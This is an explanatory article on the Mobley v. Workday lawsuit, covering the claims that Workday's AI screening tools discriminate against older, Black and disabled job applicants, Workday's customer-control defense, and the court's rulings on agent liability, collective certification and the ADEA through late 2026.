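# Mobley v. Workday: Workday's legal defense and public statements

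## What is the lawsuit about, and which Workday products does it challenge?

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* is a federal lawsuit over software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a job seeker, filed it on February 21, 2023 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita F. Lin now presides. He alleges that AI screening tools made by Workday, a business software company, discriminate against applicants by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that it only sells software, while its customers do the hiring. The case is one of the first to challenge AI in hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Unusually, Mobley sued the software vendor rather than the employers that rejected him. No court has yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

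### The parties and the allegations

Workday sells human-resources software by subscription to businesses in many industries. Its products include a platform that sits on an employer's own website and collects, processes and screens job applications. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported that Workday said in a November 2026 brief that it had more than 11,500 customer organizations.

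Mobley is an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes his complaint, which says he has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service since 2010. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 positions with companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. Typically he would see a posting on a site such as LinkedIn, follow the link to the employer's Workday page, create an account, and upload his resume or type in its contents. Some employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test.

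One of Mobley's applications was for a job at Hewlett Packard, where he was already working as a contractor. He says the requirements mirrored those of the job he was doing, and the company rejected him the next month. He also applied to Unum, an insurer, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. An email at that hour suggests automation, but it doesn't show which software made the decision or on what basis. A simple cut-off that the employer wrote itself could produce the same email.

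The complaint also describes how a program could discriminate without asking anyone's race or age. A resume can suggest both. Mobley's lists Morehouse as his college and 1995 as his graduation year, and he alleges that tools trained on biased data can pick up on such details. As for disability, he alleges that people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse on the personality tests and so are no longer considered.

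Before suing, Mobley filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. He filed it in June 2021 and the agency dismissed it in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). In his first complaint, he cited 80 to 100 applications from 2018 on; the larger figure and the earlier date come from the amended complaint. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a law firm's post on a June 2026 ruling, names Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and FaithLinh Rowe as fellow plaintiffs.

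### Two kinds of discrimination

Mobley brought federal claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an 1866 civil rights law that he invokes for race discrimination, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over. He later added a claim under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA). Most of the argument is about which of two kinds of discrimination he has to prove.

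Disparate impact is discrimination that comes from a neutral-looking practice which harms a protected group disproportionately. Nobody has to have intended the harm. A plaintiff must establish three things:

- **Disparity.** The practice has a significantly worse effect on the protected group, here for instance applicants over forty.
- **A specific practice.** The plaintiff has to identify the practice or selection criterion at issue. A general complaint about unfair hiring will not do. Mobley points to the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants.
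- **Causation.** The practice has to be what produces the disparity.

Causation is likely to be the hardest thing to prove in a case about software. If older applicants fare worse at a company, the cause may be the tool, the recruiters, or the mix of people who applied.

Intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating people worse because of a protected trait. The plaintiff has to show that they belong to a protected group, were qualified for the job, and suffered a harmful decision in circumstances that suggest a discriminatory motive, such as better treatment of comparable people outside the group. Knowing that a policy hurts a group is not the same as intending that harm. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims in July 2024 but allowed him to ask to restore them if evidence of intent emerges, so the case has gone forward on disparate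 impact.

### How a software vendor could be liable

The federal statutes bind employers and employment agencies, and on its face a software company is neither. Mobley's lawyers offered three ways around this.

One argument is that Workday is an agent of its customers. The statutes define "employer" to include any agent of an employer, and several appeals courts have read this to cover a third party to which an employer has delegated one of its traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. Such an agent can itself be liable as an employer.

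Mobley also argues that Workday is an *employment agency*, an organization that regularly finds workers for employers. Title VII and the ADA also define organizations that find jobs for workers as employment agencies, but the ADEA does not.

The remaining theory is that Workday is an *indirect employer*. This theory covers a company that does not employ a person but has some peculiar control over that person's relationship with the direct employer, and interferes with that relationship in a discriminatory way.

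In July 2024 Judge Lin let the agent theory proceed, rejected the employment-agency theory, and did not decide the indirect-employer one.

She made that ruling on a motion to dismiss, which limits what it can establish. A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end claims early, and the judge must assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true. Heather Bussing, an employment lawyer, calls it "basically a legal 'So what?'" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, because the defendant argues that even if all of this happened, the law gives the plaintiff no claim. To survive the motion, a complaint has to be plausible, which is a lower standard than probable. So when an order in this case describes Workday's software as rejecting candidates, it is generally repeating Mobley's allegations.

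### Collective action and class action

The case contains two separate attempts to sue as a group, and they work differently.

The age claim is a collective action. Under the ADEA, people must actively join such a suit, and those who do are called opt-ins. The judge may first grant preliminary certification under a lenient standard, based mostly on the complaint. This only means that potential members receive notice and can sign up. Later, once the parties have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask for decertification, and the judge looks more closely at whether the members are in similar situations. If they are not, the collective breaks up and each person has to proceed alone.

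Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The collective covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". The order defines that phrase by three conditions. First, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application. Second, the result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire. Third, either the employer must have received that result or the result must have been an automatic rejection by Workday. More than 15,000 people have opted in, and Workday now disputes that most of them meet the first condition.

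Once a court certifies a class, one or more plaintiffs represent everyone who fits its definition, and members don't have to sign up. The plaintiffs want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, but the court has not yet certified any. Press coverage has sometimes confused class actions with collectives. For example, a May 2025 Bloomberg Government headline announced a "class action", although the judge had preliminarily certified a collective.

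The plaintiffs' class motion came after its original deadline of January 16, 2026. Judge Lin cancelled that deadline two days before it arrived, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for six more months, and she wrote that they appeared to have done little of the evidence-gathering the motion needed.

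### What the three features do

Workday's November 2026 brief names Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch as challenged features. Each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and Workday bases much of its defense on that fact.

**Candidate Skills Match** belongs to Workday Recruiting, the company's subscription product for managing hiring. The May 2025 certification order quotes Workday's own description of it, given in written answers to the plaintiffs' questions. Once a customer has turned the feature on, it works like this:

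1. The AI reads the employer's job posting and the applicant's application, resume or both.
2. It extracts a set of skills from the posting and another from the applicant's materials.
3. It determines how far the applicant's skills match those of the role.
4. It reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score".

The recruiter therefore sees one of six labels. Four are grades, and the other two mark applications that have no grade. Whether such a label is a "recommendation" became a separate dispute. Judge Lin observed that a person with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation, and she left open whether the same is true of anything below "strong".

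**Spotlight** also compares an applicant with a job, but it uses more than skills. According to a joint letter the two sides filed in July 2025, quoted in PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*, its inputs are the job title and description, the location of both the role and the candidate, minimum years of experience or experience in a particular industry, education level and major, "and more". It measures how well the application fits the specific job opening, and recruiters use it when reviewing applicants.

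**Fetch** takes an open job and searches the employer's records for current employees or unsuccessful past applicants to suggest to the recruiter. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, call it a sourcing tool, as opposed to a review tool like Spotlight. The difference affects what an injury would look like. An applicant with a poor match score at least applied for the job and received an answer, while someone whom Fetch passes over may never learn that the job was open.

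The certification order also discusses the Workday Assessment Connector. Mobley alleges that this tool learns which candidates an employer disfavors and recommends fewer people like them. Workday's lawyers told the judge that it only connects to other companies' AI features, but they offered no evidence for this at the time.

### How HiredScore entered the case

Of the three features in the brief, only Candidate Skills Match was part of Workday's own recruiting platform from the start. Workday gained Spotlight and Fetch by acquiring HiredScore, a deal it completed on April 29, 2024. By then the lawsuit was more than a year old, and the amended complaint was filed two months before the purchase.

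The parties disagreed about whether applicants whom HiredScore's features had processed should receive notice of the age collective. Workday wanted them left out. It called HiredScore "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform" and, People Matters reported, said that it can run on any type of applicant tracking software. In Workday's view, only people whom Candidate Skills Match had scored or ranked belonged in the collective.

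On July 29, 2025, Judge Lin ruled against Workday, finding that the HiredScore features fall within the "job application platform" in her definition of the collective. She ordered Workday to produce by August 20 a list of customers that had enabled the features. The collective would include people whose applications were "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened using the HiredScore AI features", according to the order as quoted by HR Dive. Judge Lin wrote that differences between the scoring algorithms were a matter for the decertification stage. Workday has now raised those differences at that stage, stressing in its November 2026 filings that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data.

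### Main filings and rulings

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* covers the case to the end of 2025, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* into the summer of 2026.

- **February 21, 2023:** Mobley files the lawsuit.
- **July 17, 2023:** Workday files its first motion to dismiss.
- **January 19, 2024:** Judge Lin dismisses the complaint and allows Mobley to amend it.
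- **February 20, 2024:** Mobley files an amended complaint.
- **March 12, 2024:** Workday moves to dismiss the amended complaint.
- **July 12, 2024:** Judge Lin grants that motion in part and denies it in part.
- **February 6, 2025:** Mobley asks for preliminary certification of the age collective.
- **May 16, 2025:** Judge Lin grants preliminary certification.
- **July 29, 2025:** Judge Lin includes applicants processed by HiredScore features.
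- **December 2, 2025:** The court approves the plan for notifying potential members.
- **March 6, 2026:** Judge Lin holds that the ADEA covers job applicants and dismisses some other claims.
- **March 7, 2026:** The deadline for joining the collective, according to KCCR Radio's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.
- **May 29, 2026:** Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler rules that Workday may withhold its bias-testing data.
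- **June 22, 2026:** Judge Lin lets California-law claims proceed and grants Workday's latest motion to dismiss in part.
- **July 6, 2026:** Law360 reports that Workday may not appeal the ADEA ruling early.
- **September 24, 2026:** Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' bid for class status.
- **November 10, 2026:** Workday opposes class certification and moves to decertify the age collective.
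- **March 9, 2027:** Date of the hearing on both motions.

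## How did Workday try to have the case dismissed, and how did the court answer?

Workday has filed four motions to dismiss, one against each version of the complaint. Judge Lin granted the first in full but let Mobley amend his complaint. On each later motion, the court dismissed some claims but allowed the central one to proceed, which is that Workday's tools have a disparate impact and that Workday is liable for it as its customers' agent.

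### The first motion

In July 2023, Workday made three arguments for dismissal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. It argued that it was a software provider that helped customers screen applicants, not an employment agency, as Mobley's original complaint had treated it. It also argued that Mobley had not properly raised his intentional-discrimination claims with the EEOC before suing, as the law requires. Finally, it argued that neither Title VII nor the ADEA allows disparate-impact claims against employment agencies.

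Judge Lin rejected the argument about the EEOC, Lexis Legal News reported, but on January 19, 2024 she dismissed the complaint because Mobley had alleged too little. According to Law and the Workplace, a law-firm blog, she found hardly any detail about how he had applied or whether Workday helped to recruit anyone. He also had not alleged whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms, or both. That question still matters because the case against the vendor is much weaker if a customer writes the rule and the software only applies it.

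She also said that a better complaint would need to explain how Workday could have known Mobley's race, age or disability, and show that he was qualified for the jobs. She found that his own rejections did not yet show a broad disparity, and that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory". She allowed him to add the agent and indirect-employer theories, which his lawyers had raised only in their opposition brief and at the hearing. Thibodeau noted in *Workday's AI lawsuit defense puts responsibility on users* that the complaint grew from 16 pages to 37.

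### The second motion

Workday moved to dismiss the longer complaint on March 12, 2024, saying that Mobley "merely disguises the old theory in artful vagary". The motion addressed each of his three theories separately.

Workday argued that it was not an employment agency because it does not "procure" workers. It said that screening people who have already applied is different from finding them. It also argued that selling employers a screening tool did not make it an agency, just as Microsoft does not become a tax preparer when someone works out their taxes in Excel. Workday added that thousands of employers use its platform, so a ruling against it would have wide effects.

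Workday also argued that it was not an indirect employer. It said that customers do not have to use its tools and can stop at any time, and that it has "no ability to force a customer to make decisions in the hiring process".

On the agent theory, Workday accepted that a third party can be liable when an employer delegates a traditional function to it, and denied only that this had happened. *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* (Forman, Glasser and colleagues) quotes Workday's claim that it exercised no "administrative function traditionally exercised by the employer". Two months later, Workday tried to take back its acceptance that such delegation can make a third party liable.

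### The EEOC sides with Mobley

On April 9, 2024, the EEOC asked to file a brief supporting Mobley. It took no position on whether his allegations were true, but argued in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) that if they were, the federal statutes covered Workday under all three theories.

On "procuring", the EEOC said that employment agencies have always evaluated candidates, judged who is suitable and referred those people to employers, which they can do without recruiting anyone. In a 1977 Alabama case, a county personnel board had tested and interviewed a woman who had already applied to be an assistant town clerk, then put her on the list from which the town would hire. That court held that the board was an employment agency.

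The EEOC wrote that the Excel comparison "collapses under scrutiny". Excel makes no decisions about anyone's taxes, while Mobley alleged that Workday's system itself rejects or advances candidates. It added that the Internal Revenue Service has treated a firm selling computerized tax preparation as a tax preparer when its program goes beyond "mere mechanical assistance".

The EEOC considered Workday's lack of power over its customers irrelevant. It relied on *Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson* (1973), in which a hospital had kept a male nurse away from female patients who wanted to employ him. The hospital didn't control those patients, who were free to get care elsewhere, but it could still be liable because it controlled the nurse's access to them. The EEOC also knew of no rule that a company can have too many employers on its platform to be an employment agency.

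Workday opposed the EEOC's brief on April 23, arguing that the agency was acting as an advocate for Mobley, had repeated points already before the court, and had filed only days before Workday's reply was due. Workday also said the brief added nothing because the agency's guidance on these questions was already public. Judge Lin accepted the brief on May 2, along with Workday's response, because the issues were new and the EEOC enforces most of the statutes involved.

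### Why a software vendor can be an agent

Judge Lin issued the most important ruling so far on July 12, 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She began with the text of the statutes, which count an employer's agent as an employer, and reasoned that their ban on refusing to hire people on protected grounds therefore binds agents too. She followed appeals court decisions including the Eleventh Circuit's in *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984).

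She then reasoned that the task employers had allegedly handed to Workday, deciding who gets an interview, is at the core of hiring. On Mobley's account, Workday's software recommended some people and rejected others rather than "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth." She cited a line from Workday's website about moving candidates forward automatically, and the rejection emails that arrived at night.

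Judge Lin considered it irrelevant that software did the work. She relied on *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance & Annuity Association* (1982), in which the Second Circuit held a company liable as an agent because an employer had delegated responsibility for retirement benefits to it. The company calculated benefits from mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women, and the court did not consider how the company did the calculations. Judge Lin wrote that, if Workday were right, that company could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that underpaid women.

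This reasoning does not make most software vendors agents of the employers who use their products. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet company is not an agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Nor is an email provider whose service delivers the rejections. Workday differed because its tools allegedly took part in the decision.

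Judge Lin had also sent both sides a hypothetical before the May 14 hearing, asking who would be liable if a vendor sold a tool that it knew would screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who bought it didn't know. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know what was happening before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. Without agent liability, then, nobody in the hypothetical would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a good argument for reading "agent" broadly, but it fits Mobley's surviving disparate impact claim less well, because that kind of claim requires no intent and an applicant could still bring one against the employer.

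### The arguments Workday raised too late

At the same hearing, Workday went further than it had in its briefs and denied that agents could be separately liable. It argued that the word "agent" in the statutes only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. Workday cited *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), a Ninth Circuit decision that binds federal courts in California. It also said that if agents were liable, the statutes' separate category of employment agencies would be unnecessary.

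Judge Lin held that Workday had waived these arguments by not raising them in its briefs, but she answered them anyway. *Miller* was about individual supervisors. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned that Congress, having exempted small employers, could not have meant to expose individual employees with limited resources to liability. It also thought suing supervisors was unnecessary, because an employer facing liability will police its own employees' conduct. Judge Lin found that Workday is not an individual with limited resources, and that Mobley did not allege that customers tightly controlled Workday's tools. She also distinguished employment agencies, which find candidates, from an employer's agents, which may reject them.

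Agency law poses a harder problem than *Miller* because an agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, and employers cannot inspect Workday's proprietary scoring or supervise it as it runs. In *Algorithm as Agent*, a 2026 essay in the *Stanford Law Review*, Chang argues that customers keep a right of control even if they seldom use it, since they can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results or override them. If Chang is right, Workday's insistence that its customers are in control suggests that they never delegated the decision, but it also supports the argument that Workday is their agent.

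Chang also says that when software only recommends and a recruiter decides, what matters is how much weight the recommendation carries in practice. The recruiter has in effect delegated the decision if they almost never override the recommendation, but not if they treat it as one input among several. Judge Lin has not adopted this test, but something like it will probably be necessary for tools that produce a grade or a ranking.

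### Why the disparate-impact claims survived

Workday also argued that Mobley had not identified a specific practice, because by his own account Workday's tools varied with each customer's preferences. Judge Lin replied that he had plausibly alleged a common component, because more than 100 rejections across many industries and employers suggested that something other than the individual employers was responsible.

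The judge used the same rejections as evidence of a disparity. She compared them to an ordinary case in which one employer rejected more than a hundred qualified applicants with Mobley's traits. The comparison is generous because those applicants would have different resumes, while any weakness in Mobley's would count against him every time. On causation, she also relied on the timing of the emails, his allegations about biased training data, and research he cited on bias in algorithms, including a hiring tool that Amazon had abandoned after it disadvantaged women.

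### What Workday won in July 2024

- **Employment agency.** Judge Lin dismissed this theory without permission to amend. Mobley found the job postings himself and dealt with Workday only after deciding to apply, and screening applicants is not the same as finding them. On this point she rejected the EEOC's reading of the law.
- **Intentional discrimination.** She accepted that Mobley was plausibly qualified and that the software could have inferred his race and age from his resume. But he had no facts to suggest that Workday wanted the outcome.
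- **Aiding and abetting under FEHA.** Mobley had to show that an employer discriminated against him, that Workday knew, and that Workday gave substantial help. All his allegations were about Workday, and he accused no particular employer of discrimination. She gave him 21 days to fix this.

On August 2, 2024 Workday filed an answer denying the allegations, and the case went ahead on disparate impact alone.

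Judge Lin decided as a matter of law that a vendor can be an agent and that automation is no defense. Other courts are free to disagree, and an appeals court could reverse her. She wrote that Workday qualifies as an agent "because its tools are alleged to perform" a hiring function. She made no finding that any customer had delegated a decision to Workday, that the software had rejected Mobley, or that older, Black or disabled applicants did worse because of it. Some accounts make the ruling sound more final than it was. The headline by Forman and colleagues, for example, says the court ruled that a software vendor "is subject to" the discrimination statutes.

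### Can job applicants use the ADEA?

At the May 2024 hearing, Workday also argued for the first time that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin treated that argument as waived too, and said she would have rejected it anyway. Workday could raise it again when the plaintiffs amended the complaint again to add three people, sex-discrimination claims and new claims under FEHA. Workday made the argument in full in January 2026.

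Workday had serious authority behind it. Two federal appeals courts, the Eleventh Circuit in 2016 and the Seventh in 2019, had reached the same conclusion with all their judges sitting. Neither decision binds a court in California, where a federal judge had gone the other way in *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017). Workday attacked *Rabin* in two ways:

- **Congress.** Lawmakers had tried and failed to amend the ADEA to cover applicants, which in Workday's view showed that it did not already cover them. On March 6, 2026 Judge Lin answered that the Supreme Court has rejected arguments of this kind, HR Dive (2026) reported.
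- **Deference to the EEOC.** Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and Workday said that *Rabin* had depended on it. Judge Lin disagreed. She added that courts may still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive, and she was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that the ADEA protects applicants.

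Bussing calls these arguments "sketchy" and guesses that Workday's strategy is to fight everything and delay. The main argument is stronger than that suggests, since two full appeals courts have accepted its conclusion. The stakes are also high, because the entire age collective depends on this claim.

Workday might use *Loper Bright* to attack the agent theory as well, especially since the EEOC removed its AI hiring guidance from its website in January 2025. Chang thinks this would fail because Judge Lin based the theory on the statutes' own words and did not defer to the EEOC, and her July 2024 reasoning supports his view.

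Workday won part of the March motion. Judge Lin dismissed the FEHA claims because the plaintiffs, some of whom live outside California, had not connected those claims to the state. She also dismissed the ADA claim of Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, because Hughes had not explained how the tools would disadvantage people with physical disabilities. The ruling did not affect Mobley's disability claim. Judge Lin gave the plaintiffs until March 27 to fix the dismissed claims, and Bussing predicted that they would simply do so.

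### Does California law reach applicants elsewhere?

The plaintiffs' amended complaint alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools at its California headquarters, and that applicants are scored and rejected from there. Workday again moved to dismiss. On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin let the claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) proceed. HR Dive reported that Workday had not challenged the headquarters allegations.

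Workday argued that applying FEHA to people outside California would stretch state law beyond the state's borders. According to Duane Morris, Judge Lin answered that applying the law to conduct inside California does not do this, wherever the applicant lives. Workday also argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were. Lin rejected this under *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that a company acting as an employer's agent can itself be liable when it carries out activities that FEHA regulates. Chang notes that since October 2025, California's regulations have defined "agent" to include those who perform an employer's traditional functions through an automated decision system.

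The ruling may let the plaintiffs pursue age discrimination claims under state law even if a higher court agrees with Workday about the ADEA. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) describes the FEHA claims as nationwide. They could become so, but the court has not certified a nationwide class.

Hughes's disability claim also came back. She now alleged that hiring algorithms can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery. Workday objected only that Judge Lin had not permitted this new theory, and Lin held that she had. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* pointed out that Workday did not contest whether the allegations were sufficient.

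Judge Lin granted the rest of the motion. FaithLinh Rowe had added a claim that the tools discriminate against Asian Americans, and the plaintiffs had added a theory that Workday is liable as a direct employer because it uses the same procedures to hire its own staff. The judge dismissed both because the plaintiffs had added them without permission, so she did not decide whether either had merit. Mobley's race claim, which concerns Black applicants, continues.

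### The refused appeal

A party usually has to wait for a final judgment before appealing, but a federal judge can allow an earlier appeal on an important legal question. On March 27, 2026, the day the plaintiffs filed their new complaint, Workday asked for permission to appeal the ADEA ruling early. It later argued that the appeal was still needed despite the new complaint, according to Mealey's *Workday* (2026).

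Judge Lin refused in early July to allow an immediate appeal. She held that it would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). She had already preliminarily certified the age collective, and the two sides were still exchanging evidence. A win for Workday on appeal would have left the race, sex and disability claims in place. Workday can raise the question again after a final judgment, but by then the parties may have fought the whole age case under a reading of the ADEA that the Ninth Circuit could still reject.

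## Do Workday's customers control the screening, as the company says?

Customers control much of the screening. They decide whether to switch on Workday's AI features, what to do with the results, and whom to hire. But the AI produces the scores, and it could give older, Black, female or disabled applicants worse ones even though customers make those decisions. Workday set out its customer-control defense in detail in March 2025, when it opposed sending notice to potential members of the age collective, and raised it again in two filings in November 2026.

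### What Workday says its customers do

In its March 2025 brief, Workday relied on a declaration (a written statement made under penalty of perjury) by Jamie Moore. According to the declaration, Workday Recruiting is a product that customers buy and run themselves, apart from some help with setup and technical problems. Every customer gets the same "off the shelf" software, as buyers of Microsoft Word do, and can "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features. Workday added that many customers have no AI switched on.

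Even when the AI is on, the customer can open and review every application. According to the brief, some customers read applications one at a time. Others sort applicants into groups and send mass rejection emails they have written themselves, and some look only at people a contact has recommended. Workday said it favors none of these methods, though it stresses to customers the importance of human decision-making.

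Workday also said it has no access to applicants' data because its customer contracts forbid it. It compared Mobley's request for applicants' contact details to asking Microsoft for information on everyone who had ever used Word's paperclip assistant.

Moore's declaration is good evidence of what the software allows customers to do, but much weaker evidence of what they actually do, because Workday says in the same brief that it has no information about how customers reviewed applications. The comparison with Word also helps the plaintiffs, because if every customer gets the same software, a bias built into it could affect applicants at every employer that turns the feature on.

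### How an employer's rule differs from an AI score

Workday Recruiting lets customers automate some steps, and the brief's main example is relocation. An employer can ask applicants whether they would move to where the job is and set the software to reject everyone who says no. The software then sends those applicants a rejection email, immediately or later, as the employer chooses. This requires no AI, since the software only compares an answer with a setting. An employer can also automatically reject people who lack authorization to work where the job is.

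Workday offers such rules as another explanation for rejections that arrived within hours or at night. The explanation is plausible for emails like the one Mobley received from Unum at 1:50 a.m. Workday also pointed out that the people who had joined Mobley gave no time zones for themselves or the employers. But it did not show that such a rule had rejected any of these people. Each employer's settings would be far better evidence than the time on an email.

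The employer writes the relocation rule and knows in advance which applicants it will reject. Candidate Skills Match instead gives the employer a label that depends on how the AI processes the resume and the job posting, so the employer cannot tell from its own settings why one applicant is rated "good" and another "low".

With Spotlight, the employer may well have chosen the qualifications, but the software judges whether a resume meets them. In an August 2026 release note, Workday described a new grading method that customers can choose to adopt. Applicants who meet all the basic qualifications included in the scoring get an A or a B, and the rest get a C or a D. Preferred qualifications help separate A from B and C from D.

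A relocation rule might have a disparate impact, for instance if older applicants are less willing to move. The employer would then be responsible, since the software only carried out the employer's instruction. A rule that rejected everyone with a "low" label would be harder to classify, because the employer would have chosen the cut-off but Workday's AI would determine who fell below it.

### What customer control can answer

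Three questions are easy to confuse here: who makes the final decision, whether the scores disadvantage a protected group, and whether they caused any rejections.

Customer control mainly concerns who makes the final decision, which is the employer if Workday's account is right. This gives Workday only a limited defense, because under Judge Lin's July 2024 ruling, a vendor can be an agent if its software takes part in the decision, even if it doesn't make the final one.

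Whether the scores disadvantage a group is a separate question. Answering it would require comparing the scores of, for example, applicants over and under forty who sought similar jobs. Any gap would exist whether or not recruiters followed the scores.

An employer's control over the screening also affects whether a score caused a rejection. A score cannot have caused one if the employer had the feature turned off or the recruiter never looked at the result. But if a recruiter receives 500 applications and reads only the 50 with the best labels, an applicant labeled "low" loses any chance of an interview because of the score, even though a person made every decision. How often this happens will vary by employer, which makes causation harder to prove for a large group.

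### The 2025 ruling on the age collective

Workday argued in 2025 that these differences should stop the age claim from going ahead as a collective action. It said that thousands of employers used the software in their own ways, so no single policy had affected everyone. Workday also responded to Mobley's allegation that the tools learn from an employer's current staff. If so, it said, a tool at a company with mostly older staff would favor older applicants.

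Workday also argued that the plaintiffs had little in common. All four people who had joined Mobley admitted under oath that they had applied for some jobs without meeting the requirements. One said he had done so "just because they were there". Another had got a job at Target after applying through Workday. Mobley could document or recall only 20 of his unsuccessful Workday applications. That could hurt him later, because Judge Lin had inferred a disparity from his allegation of more than 100 rejections.

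Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California nevertheless granted preliminary certification on May 16, 2025. She found that Mobley had adequately alleged a "unified policy", because in his account the same AI recommendation system had processed everyone's applications. The central issue is whether that system has a disparate impact on people over forty. She reasoned that the same evidence could settle this for the whole collective, regardless of how much weight each employer gave to the results.

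Workday had also claimed that the collective had no members, because its software does not recommend anyone. Judge Lin disagreed, quoting Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and the company's own description of the match labels. The labels are stronger evidence than the website, since "job recommendations" could mean jobs suggested to candidates. Mobley's theory covers any AI that takes part in the decision, so a person with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation even if the software cannot reject people by itself.

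The definition of the collective already accounts for some of the differences between customers. It excludes applicants to employers that kept the AI turned off, and applicants whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen. The case therefore does not cover the relocation rule.

For everyone else, Judge Lin cited *Ellis v. Costco* (2012), a case about sex discrimination in promotions. Costco's expert had found no sign of discrimination in some regions, but the court accepted nationwide statistics because Costco's top management set its promotion practices. Likewise, she wrote, Workday's AI does not have to disadvantage older applicants at every employer if statistics can show that it disadvantages them overall. Workday could still argue that employers' preferences cause any disparity, but evidence about how the system works could settle that question for the whole collective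 too.

The members did not have to be qualified for the jobs. Judge Lin described their injury as having to compete on unequal terms. That injury is enough for people who plan to apply again to seek an order stopping the practice, although their qualifications could affect whether they receive money.

Workday asked for a stricter standard because the two sides had already exchanged some evidence. Judge Lin refused, partly because it would reward parties for holding evidence back. She also noted that Workday had submitted only deposition excerpts, four written answers and one declaration. Her ruling therefore rests mainly on Mobley's allegations about the software, and she left Workday free to show later that its AI does not work in a unified way.

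The hearing also showed that Workday has more access to data than its brief suggested. Its lawyers acknowledged that it can see which customers have turned on AI features, and confirmed that it can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agrees. Workday also hosts the applicants' data, and its contracts make an exception for court orders. HR Dive reported that Judge Lin later gave Workday until September 10, 2025, to provide an administrator with a list of employers.

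### Did Workday's AI reject 1.1 billion applications?

The evidence does not support the common claim that Workday's AI rejected 1.1 billion applications. The May 2025 order may have helped spread the number, because it quotes Workday as stating that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday".

Workday wrote those words while working out what Mobley's own figures would imply, to argue that his proposed collective was too large. Mobley had estimated that employers received 266 million applications through Workday in 2023 and made 24 million job offers, which leaves 242 million applications without an offer. At that rate, the total over the roughly four and a half years between September 2020 and the brief is about 1.1 billion.

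Moore's declaration gives a similar figure, stating that customers received more than 1.1 billion applications through Workday Recruiting between 2020 and 2024. Neither figure counts rejections by AI. Moore's counts applications received, including some that led to jobs and many that went to employers that had no AI switched on.

The number of people is also much smaller than the number of applications. Sheilah Johnson-Rocha said she had applied for about 2,000 jobs, most of them through Workday. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) described the collective as "believed to include millions of job applicants", an estimate of who might qualify. Just over 15,000 people eventually joined.

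### The plaintiffs' case for a class action

The plaintiffs asked for class certification on September 14, 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by Columbus' BIN 1230. They argue that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' current employees so that it can identify promising candidates. If a company's past hiring favored some groups, the AI could learn to prefer applicants who resemble those employees. Workday disputes this and says its tools evaluate job qualifications, not protected characteristics.

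Proof that the training works this way would help the plaintiffs explain any disparity. It would not solve the problem Workday raised in 2025, because workforces differ and the bias might vary from one to another.

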